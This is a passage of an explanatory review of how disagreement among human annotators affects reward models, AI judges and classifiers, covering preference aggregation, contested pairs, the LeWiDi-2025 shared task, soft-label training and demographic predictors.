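The average win rates are all correct (55% for six, 72.5% for eight and 22.5% for ten), but the model predicts that most people prefer eight minutes to six, when most prefer six. Six would have come first if the dataset had not included the ten-minute answer. The 55 people could also have made six win by pretending to like eight least. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts give annotators this incentive to misreport their preferences.

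In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) tested how often the choice of comparisons matters for real opinions. They estimated how strongly different groups favored each answer to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%.

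Eight minutes is a sensible compromise because everyone ranks it first or second, but a compromise can also be something nobody likes. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee. They also trained a language model on the choices of two simulated annotators, one preferring short sentences and the other long ones, and it wrote many medium-length sentences.

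### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the risk to minorities with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families. The values below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Students | Share of users | Value of the information | Choice |
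|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | −1 | Leave it out |
| Low income | 20% | +20 | Include it |

Including the information is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 on average. But only 20% of the choices favor it, so its score is lower by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. The score would be the same if the information were worth 2,000 to low-income students, because these choices don't measure how much anyone cares.

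Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of outputs by average value from anonymous choices, even with unlimited data. Bradley–Terry training does recover it when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, as random mistakes might. The researchers also acknowledge an advantage of giving less weight to strong preferences, since a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

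### Predicting a range of scores

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each output. In one version, the model predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, s, for each output, and the probability that someone prefers A is:

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 60/40 split, the fraction inside Φ must be about 0.25. A small gap between the means with small deviations can give the same value as a large gap with large deviations, so a single pair can't show how widely opinions vary. The model has to estimate that variation from other comparisons. For example, an output that divides people should have win rates fairly close to 50% against most others.

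The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the more harmless one in the other. The models were trained on both halves combined, without labels showing which instruction applied. Hidden context accounted for an estimated 47% of the variation in scores, compared with 11% for the helpfulness data alone and 23% for the harmlessness data alone.

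The combined data also made reward models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The "cautious" versions below score each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, which penalizes responses that do badly by either standard.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matched people's choices about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
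| Mean and deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a set of possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probabilities for a set of possible scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious scoring. Without it, both new models did worse than the standard one. The test used two sets of instructions, and the conflict between them was much more clear-cut than most disagreements between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count momentary irrationality as hidden context, so a wide range of scores may reflect occasion noise as easily as persistent disagreement.

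### Why annotators prefer different responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined real disagreements in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), three to five annotators rated each response separately, and Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from the differences between ratings in about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

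The researchers developed ten categories of causes of disagreement, in four classes, from 100 contested pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The shares total more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
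|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt is unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the AI's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
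| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

For an unclear prompt to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described itself as a server and the other imitated the server's command line. For a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, the responses differed mainly in length, at 356 and 53 words.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' errors. The table doesn't establish this, because its "errors" are mistakes in the AI's response, which annotators may overlook or judge more or less harshly. It has no category for an annotator who clicked the wrong button, and nobody asked the annotators to choose again to check for such slips. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so researchers who look for a reason behind a disagreement will usually find one, even if the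 real cause was a slip.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which added direct comparisons to HelpSteer2, used a language model to classify the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors, which the researchers attribute to instructions to focus on substance. The figure covers all pairs, not only contested ones, and may exclude length. Annotators may also be influenced by length or format without mentioning it.

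### Contested pairs in reward models

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They wanted the models to give contested pairs smaller score differences than pairs on which annotators agreed on a preference. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict the combined ratings gave average score differences of 1.57 for agreed preferences, 1.22 for contested pairs and 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered tied. Zhang and colleagues describe contested pairs as scoring much like agreed ones, but 1.22 is about halfway between the averages for agreed preferences and ties.

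Standard models were no better than guessing at identifying strongly contested pairs. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted an annotator's choice, and its detection score, which is the chance that the model rates a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing would give a detection score of 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
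|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority choice | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every annotator's choice | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and deviation, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and deviation, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating from 1 to 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The earlier method is from Siththaranjan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues changed it to learn how many annotators called each pair a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. The model in the last row classifies a response as divisive if it predicts ratings of both 1 and 5.

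Zhang and colleagues suggest using such models to find contested pairs when developers can't afford several annotators for each pair. A detection score of 0.648 is better than chance, but given one contested pair and one that people agree on, the model would rank the wrong one as more divisive about 35% of the time. Developers who removed every pair it flagged would lose many that people agree on.

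### Contested pairs in AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges to compare AI systems' responses. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs, almost the same as for agreed preferences (73.1%), but in only 42.6% of ties. The range was narrower on HelpSteer2, with 57.3% for contested pairs, 64.6% for agreed preferences and 51.9% for ties.

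Some researchers argue that an ideal judge would call a pair of responses a tie when annotators disagree about which is better. That would avoid penalizing a system for choosing a reasonable minority answer, but it would also blur Xu and colleagues' distinction between ties and disagreement, because people who firmly prefer different responses don't think the two are equally good.

When one response in a contested MultiPref pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also used their rating model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on AI judges. For 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. In six other cases, one system had asked the user to clarify an unclear prompt,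 and that system lost in five of them. They recommend limiting general benchmarks to prompts on which people agree.

### What annotator information adds

Shirali and colleagues asked how much a developer must know about annotators to train a language model on the average of different groups' preferences. They studied methods such as DPO, which train the model on preferences without a separate reward model. In their setup, each group scores responses in its own way, and its members choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model.

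Anonymous choices are not enough to learn the ranking by average score. Shirali and colleagues also prove that most practical methods can't use them to estimate how much the strength of preferences varies between groups. Knowing that the same person made two of the choices is enough to estimate this variation. If p is the overall share of choices for A, the variance in people's chances of choosing A is:

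variance = P(the same person would choose A twice) − p²

In the population with a firm 60/40 split, 60% of people would choose "six" twice, so the variance is 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24. If everyone instead has the same slight preference, a given person would choose "six" twice 36% of the time, so the variance is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0. A second model can learn from different comparisons which choices tend to come from the same person and then estimate how a repeat would turn out, so annotators don't have to repeat a comparison. The researchers use the variance to correct DPO, which otherwise assumes that the share of people choosing A depends only on the average score difference. In a simulation, the correction moved the model away from a compromise and toward the responses with the highest average score.

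A developer who has one choice from every group for every pair can learn the right average by training only on unanimous pairs. Suppose two groups prefer A by 2 points and a third prefers B by 5. The average difference is −1/3, so B is better on average, although A gets 59% of the choices. With one person from each group, the chances of a unanimous result are:

- All choose A: σ(2) × σ(2) × σ(−5) = 0.5%
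- All choose B: σ(−2) × σ(−2) × σ(5) = 1.4%

Three annotators compare the same two responses, and their score differences are 2, 2 and −5. The logarithm of the ratio between the probability that all three choose the first response and the probability that all three choose the second is the sum of these differences, −1, and dividing by three gives the average. But the annotators disagree more than 98% of the time, and this method discards those choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss function that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the right average must ignore every pair with disagreement.

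This is an argument for discarding contested pairs only if the panel has one person from each group, in which case the filter favors B. If a developer instead asked three people at random and kept the unanimous results, A would win about 75% of them because it is the more common choice.

The method also relies on people sometimes choosing the response they like less, and doing so less often when they care more. In the student-aid example, where everyone always chooses their preferred option, the method would have no unanimous pairs to learn from. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases people may not have stable scores.

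They tested the method on HH-RLHF with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. It raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But to build the training data, they drew new choices for each pair until all three groups agreed, which a developer can't do with real people. As a more practical option, they suggest training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the data. This uses every choice but requires the developer to know which group each annotator belongs to.

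### Preferences that the candidate responses conceal

Annotators can disagree only about the options they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* examined this problem in a separate survey before the Community Alignment dataset was collected. YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, in the same five countries as the dataset. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four responses, most of them selected to express different values, such as traditional versus secular values, or survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

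People in every country varied widely in which values they preferred. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Annotators usually choose among several responses drawn independently from a model. On average, these sets of four included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. If someone asks for help with a loss and all four responses are secular, annotators can't show a preference for a religious one.

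The researchers had one model write four responses together and told it to represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53%. They then tested whether models could learn each kind of value from the PRISM dataset, whose responses came from 21 models. Models fine-tuned on the original responses hardly changed, while those fine-tuned on the more varied responses beat their starting versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses for training and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that the varied responses contain the relevant contrasts, but not how well a model learns from people's own conflicting choices.

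Community Alignment used the new method for its 233,319 comparisons, 66% of which are in languages other than English. Annotators explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, enough to show roughly how opinion divides. MultiPref has four people per pair, so it shows this much less precisely.

These findings also suggest that, among the causes of disagreement Zhang and colleagues identified, length and format may dominate because models' responses often differ in those ways while expressing similar values. A dataset can therefore have high agreement even if its annotators have very different values.

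### Training on clear preferences

Other researchers have found that leaving out less clear-cut pairs can improve training. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that most preference datasets have one choice per pair. If 95% of people would prefer A, a single choice of A is close to the truth, but if 55% would, it greatly overstates the preference. Estimating such a split to within 10 percentage points would take dozens of annotators per pair, so they propose a cheaper filter:

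1. Train a reward model on all the pairs.
2. Use it to score both responses in each pair.
3. Keep the pairs with the largest score differences and train a new reward model on them.
4. Use that model to train a language model.

The experiments used HH-RLHF and three language models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the one annotators chose in the dataset. For the two smaller datasets, it gives the best result among the sizes tested.

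| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with large score differences | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The filter produced substantial gains with less data, and it also helped DPO. The table gives the filter's result at the best of several subset sizes, which somewhat inflates its advantage over using all pairs. It doesn't inflate the advantage over random subsets, because the table gives their best size too. Stricter filtering generally reduced performance, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

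It is less clear whether the filter removes pairs that people disagree about. HH-RLHF has only one human choice per pair, so Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 was more consistent on pairs with large score differences, but this doesn't show that people agree on those pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that using small score differences to identify contested pairs worked no better than guessing. The filter may mainly remove pairs whose responses are hard for a reward model to tell apart, whether or not people disagree about them.

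### Filtering by agreement

The HelpSteer datasets are filtered by human agreement. HelpSteer2 excludes samples on which annotators differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total, though the HelpSteer2 paper acknowledges that such differences can be subjective. In slides about the dataset's successor, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues justify strict quality control with the phrase "Garbage in; Garbage out".

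*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a stricter procedure. Three to five annotators compare each pair, and the dataset's builders keep the three ratings that agree most. If those three differ by more than two points, they discard the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that an annotator missed something important. They also leave overall ties out of reward-model training.

This procedure can hide a large minority. If five people choose between two responses and each preference is equally strong, at least three must choose the same response. The three closest choices will then always be unanimous, so a three-to-two split will look like full agreement. In a population that always divides 60/40, most members of a five-person panel will choose the response that 60% prefer 68% of the time. Over many similar pairs, filtering would raise the score difference from 0.41 to 0.77.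 The public data can't show how often this happened because NVIDIA released no more than three individual preferences per pair.

Reward model builders have good reason to distrust a lone dissenter. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators, because one dissent among three may be a wrong click. Two people are much less likely to make the same mistake independently. A filter based on this reasoning would remove a four-to-one split before a three-to-two split. Keeping only the three closest choices treats both splits the same way.

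### Whether better accuracy shows that discarded pairs were noise

If a reward model scores higher on a benchmark after training on filtered data, that doesn't show the discarded pairs were noise when the benchmark leaves out the same kind of pair. HelpSteer2's validation data, for example, come from the same filtered collection as its training data. Suppose people agree about which answers are correct but firmly disagree about how long an answer should be. A model trained and tested only on pairs people agreed on would learn to recognize correct answers and score well, even though everyone's preferences about length were real.

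Putting contested pairs back into the test is not enough if the test measures only accuracy. Consider two reward models that predict how people will choose in the population with a firm 60/40 split:

| Predicted share for "six" | Accuracy on individual choices | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 60% | 1.23 |

Both models have the same accuracy because they predict "six" every time, but the model that gets the proportions right has a lower loss. Lin and colleagues' filtered reward models were about as accurate as the others on held-out pairs, but more confident. Lin and colleagues call the models' average confidence "calibrated accuracy" and treat the increase as an improvement. But a model that becomes more confident without being right more often may be overstating how much people agree.

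Zhang and colleagues compared training on the majority choice with training on every annotator's choice, using data that included contested pairs. For the Bradley–Terry models, accuracy was higher with the majority choice by 1.5 percentage points on MultiPref and 0.5 on HelpSteer2. With 500 test pairs, differences this small could be due to chance. The dissenting choices therefore did little harm to accuracy, but they didn't improve it either. Both versions trained on the contested pairs, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when developers discard them.

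The detection scores are better evidence that disagreements are not just random slips. If slips were equally likely on every pair, no model could predict from the text which pairs people would disagree about, but the best models did somewhat better than chance. The disagreements could still be errors, because people may make more slips on long or confusing responses.

A fairer test would train one reward model only on pairs annotators agreed on, and another on the same number of pairs, some of them contested, with every annotator's choice kept. A new panel would then judge contested pairs that neither model had seen. If the second model better predicted how the panel's votes split, the choices left out of the first model's training would contain a pattern that other people share. If it did no better, a developer could drop those choices with more confidence, at least for that dataset and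 kind of model.

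## Classifiers trained on the full spread of judgments

Classifiers are well suited to testing whether disagreement helps training, because researchers can change only the labels and keep the network and texts the same. Few studies have done this cleanly.

### Three training targets

Suppose ten annotators judge whether the comment "Only an idiot eats runny eggs" is toxic. Seven, including Ana, say it is, and three, including Ben, say it isn't. A developer can turn their judgments into three different training targets.

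| Target | What the classifier should output |
|---|---|
| Majority label | "Toxic" |
| Soft label | 70% "toxic", 30% "not toxic" |
| Each annotator's own label | "Toxic" for Ana, "not toxic" for Ben, and so on |

If the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of q, the soft-label loss is:

loss = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With the majority label, the loss is just −log q.

| q | Soft-label loss | Majority-label loss |
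|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

The soft-label loss is lowest at 0.70, while the majority-label loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more certain.

Majority labels from small panels carry some information about disagreement. If 70% of a population finds a certain kind of comment toxic and three random people judge each comment, the majority will say "toxic" 78% of the time. A classifier trained on many such comments will predict "toxic" with a probability near 78% rather than 100%.

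The average loss over the ten individual labels is the same as the soft-label loss, so individual labels add information only if the classifier also uses the identity of the annotator who gave each one. Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. One gives each annotator a separate output on top of a shared network. The other learns an embedding for each annotator and combines it with the text. The second design works better when there are thousands of annotators who each supply few labels. A developer can also put a person's ID or earlier labels in a language model's prompt. Counting the predicted labels for all annotators then gives the proportion for each label.

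### The 2025 shared task

Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions for systems that predict how people's judgments vary. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for at least one of four datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
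| MP | Whether a reply on social media is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 |
| Par | How close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VEN | Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 |

VEN contains the labels from the first round of VariErr.

Teams could predict the proportions of labels for each item, the label each annotator gave, or both. For MP and VEN, the organizers scored proportions by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual proportions. Predicting 90/10 for a 70/30 split gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. For the two rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. They scored predictions of each annotator's label by error rate or, for ratings, by the average distance from the annotator's actual rating as a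 fraction of the scale. Lower scores are better on every measure.

The stronger of two baselines gave every item the most common answer in the training data.

| Dataset | Proportions: baseline | Proportions: best team | Individuals: baseline | Individuals: best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | 1.170 | 0.746 (−36%) | 0.239 | 0.156 (−35%) |
| MP | 0.518 | 0.422 (−19%) | 0.316 | 0.289 (−9%) |
| Par | 3.231 | 0.983 (−70%) | 0.362 | 0.080 (−78%) |
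| VEN | 0.595 | 0.233 (−61%) | 0.345 | 0.124 (−64%) |

The best teams predicted proportions better than the baseline on all four datasets. Predicting which MP annotators would find a reply ironic was much harder, and only one team did significantly better than always giving the most common label. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that MP had too many annotators. That can't be the whole explanation, because CSC had more annotators and far fewer labels from each (about 37, against 186 for MP), yet teams improved on its baseline much more. Annotators' habits may be easier to learn from CSC's six-point scale than from MP's yes-or-no question.

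The overall winner on both tasks, Opt-ICL, was a language model trained on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of disagreement and then on the competition data. When it predicted a person's label, its prompt included as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit. The team found that these labels greatly improved its predictions on every competition dataset, while training on the extra datasets helped only with irony.

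Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the runner-up, which needed no training. They gave GPT-4o ten of a person's earlier labels, asked it to predict the next one, and counted the predictions to get the proportion for each label. Their models often predicted unanimity where people had split. For example, when someone reminisced about old Indian coins and another user replied "How old are you?", the models predicted no irony, but more than half of the annotators saw it.

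A third team, twinhter, had the best scores on Par and VEN with a much smaller model, which it trained on every pair of text and annotator. It also used the annotators' written explanations. It is unclear from the competition report whether these included explanations for the test items, which would have made the task far easier, since an explanation often reveals the label. When Ignatev and colleagues added explanations only to the ten examples, GPT-4o's error rate on VEN fell only from 25% to 23%.

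It is sometimes possible to predict how a group will split without information about the individual annotators. On irony, a team that used no such information tied with Opt-ICL for first place in predicting proportions.

The baselines ignore the text, so beating them is a weak test, and the competition included no standard comparison with a classifier trained on majority labels. Its results show that disagreement is partly predictable, but they don't show that training on disagreement works better than training on a majority vote.

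### Soft labels compared with majority labels

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) made that comparison in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, someone who says she won't get a COVID-19 vaccine because she wants to have children leaves out the premise that the vaccine causes infertility. At least three annotators judged each of 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 or immigration, and two validators reviewed their work.

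The researchers trained two classifiers that use only word frequencies. They also trained two versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, one on majority labels and the other on soft labels from the Dawid–Skene model. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Cross-validation, 1,333 tweets | Test, 149 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, support vector classifier | 0.425 | 0.391 |
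| Word frequencies, logistic regression | 0.629 | 0.575 |
| DeBERTa, majority labels | 0.676 | 0.647 |
| DeBERTa, Dawid–Skene soft labels | 0.694 | 0.676 |

Pastor and Oostdijk conclude that disagreement is a useful signal for this task, though they call the evidence preliminary. The gain on the test set is tiny. The published rates imply that the soft-label version found 36 of 51 enthymemes instead of 31 but raised two more false alarms, so it classified three more tweets correctly.

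They report that the gain was largest in finding enthymemes, where annotators disagree most, and take this as a sign that the model learned from borderline cases. But on the larger cross-validation set, the soft-label version found slightly fewer enthymemes (64.8% instead of 67.1%) and did better overall because it raised fewer false alarms.

The two versions also differed in their loss functions. The soft-label version used focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly, while the other used ordinary cross-entropy with extra weight for the rarer class. Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

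Another problem is that Dawid–Skene soft labels are probabilities that a label is correct, adjusted for each annotator's estimated reliability, rather than vote proportions. Reliability may have mattered a great deal here, since Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches, depending mainly on who annotated them. The improvement could therefore come from discounting some annotators' labels as errors rather than from preserving disagreement. Training the same model with the same loss on majority labels, vote proportions and Dawid–Skene probabilities would show which explanation is right.

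### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compared all three targets more cleanly, using the same data and cross-entropy loss for each. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labeled its comments as sexist or not, and the annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments.

The table shows results for two small Arabic language models, averaged over the three dialects. Macro-F1 measures how well a model predicts the majority label, and Manhattan distance measures how far its predictions are from the proportions of annotators who chose each label.

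| Training target | Macro-F1 | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.751 | 0.508 |
| Soft label | 0.751 | 0.486 |
| Each annotator's own label | 0.755 | 0.470 |

Training on disagreement didn't clearly change macro-F1 in any of 16 comparisons with training on majority labels. It clearly improved the distance in four comparisons and clearly worsened it in one.

The small average improvement from soft labels also came with a trade-off. In seven of eight combinations of model and test set, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments, but in six of the eight they moved predictions further away on unanimous ones. The same pattern would appear if the models simply became less certain about every comment. Suppose a classifier gives a 95% probability of "sexist" to two comments, one that all three annotators called sexist and one that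 only two did. If it lowers both probabilities to 85%, its distance from the annotators' judgments falls from 0.57 to 0.37 on the contested comment and rises from 0.10 to 0.30 on the unanimous one, even though it is no better at identifying which comment people disagree about.

The models did learn a little about that. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured this with the kind of detection score Zhang and colleagues used for reward models, on which guessing would score 0.5. The soft-label models scored between 0.60 and 0.66, the majority-label models between 0.58 and 0.65, and a classifier based on word frequencies between 0.59 and 0.60. The best reward models detected contested pairs about as well.

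Disagreement was more useful for understanding the models' errors. The majority-label models, and GPT-5.6 Terra given a prompt and examples, were wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments but only 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. When three annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator departs from the majority a third of the time, so the models departed from it about as often as the annotators did. Many of the answers counted as errors match the outvoted annotator's label.

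Models with similar scores also made different mistakes. On all three dialects together, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.80 and the better trained model had 0.77, so a developer who looked only at macro-F1 would not notice the difference. GPT-5.6 Terra was wrong most often about comments that one of the three annotators had called sexist, while the trained models were wrong most often about comments that two had called sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag religious advice about modest dress, which the annotators mostly didn't consider sexist. The trained models tended to miss statements that prescribe roles for women without insulting them.

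### What the scores reward

As in the simulations of panel size, a model scored against annotators' proportions has to reproduce their mistakes to get a perfect score. This affects the shared task because VEN uses only the labels from VariErr's first round. For 15% of those labels, no annotator who had given the label stood by it in the second round. A system that correctly left out those labels would score worse than one that reproduced them.

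The share of disagreement that comes from slips depends on the task. When Bazaid and Zubiaga had annotators judge 96 comments again in a later batch, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time. If slips are equally likely on every comment, about 3% of the labels are slips. Slips would then make about one in ten truly unanimous comments look contested and account for roughly a fifth of the contested comments, so most of the disagreement would be persistent. This assumption probably overstates the effect of slips, since people are likely to waver more on borderline comments. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four other tasks in which annotators were inconsistent around 25% of the time.

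Even if annotators made no slips, a model that predicted the population's split exactly would not get a perfect score against a small panel. Suppose 70% of people would call a reply ironic, and five of them, the average number in MP, judge it. A model that outputs exactly 70% will still have an average distance of 0.35 from the five people's labels. The winning distance on MP, averaged over all replies, was 0.42, so no model could probably remove some of the remaining error. In Par, VEN and the Arabic study, the same three or four people judged every item in a dataset or dialect, so a model can learn to predict their judgments very well and still be wrong about everyone else's.

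If a model accurately predicts an individual's labels, those labels follow a stable pattern, but the pattern may not reflect a valid judgment. One of Par's four annotators usually gave unrelated questions a 0 unless they contradicted each other, while the others used negative ratings. Ignatev and colleagues found that their models copied this habit and never predicted a 0 for the two annotators who rarely gave one. The models would copy the habit equally well whether the annotator had a considered view of what 0 means or had misread the instructions.

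A model can also get better at predicting individuals' labels by learning only how often each person uses a label, without learning anything about why they disagree over a particular comment. For example, the three Moroccan annotators called between 33% and 55% of comments sexist. They all did well on test comments with clear answers, so Bazaid and Zubiaga think they had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist.

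### Demographics as a substitute for identity

If age, gender or education predicted people's labels, a developer could estimate the views of people who had never labeled anything. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding these attributes improves a toxicity classifier that already has a separate output for each annotator. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

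The researchers used 111,780 labels from 5,002 people and added a layer to the network for each demographic group, so that predictions for people in the same group shared some of the calculation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. The table gives macro-F1 for predicting men's and women's labels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
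|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

Using real demographic groups gave no significant improvement over using random groups or no groups, and the results were similar for age, education and sexual orientation. But the classifier had already learned from each person's own labels, so demographics may have added little information.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested demographics separately from individual identity. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

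For new texts labeled by annotators the model had seen in training, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Annotator ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For annotators the model had never seen, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

To explain the difference, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set with annotators who shared a common combination. Demographics improved predictions mostly for the unique ones. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to predict her ratings from how she rated other texts, without having to learn anything about Hispanic women in their forties.

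The same thing may have happened in the shared task. One team's classifier improved when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity, but every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The politeness result is harder to reconcile with the NUTMEG experiment, in which separate labels for demographic groups improved predictions for new annotators on the same dataset. NUTMEG's classifiers predicted labels for each group, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing.

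A few of a person's own labels seem to predict their other judgments better than demographics do. GPT-4o had no training on the shared task's annotators, so ten labels from a new person would presumably help it about as much as ten from someone in the test, though nobody in the competition tried this.

Demographics may still matter when a text concerns the annotator's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that LGBTQ annotators tend to find homophobic comments more toxic than other people do. Their dataset covered toxicity of every kind, and they expect demographic information to help more with comments about the groups themselves.
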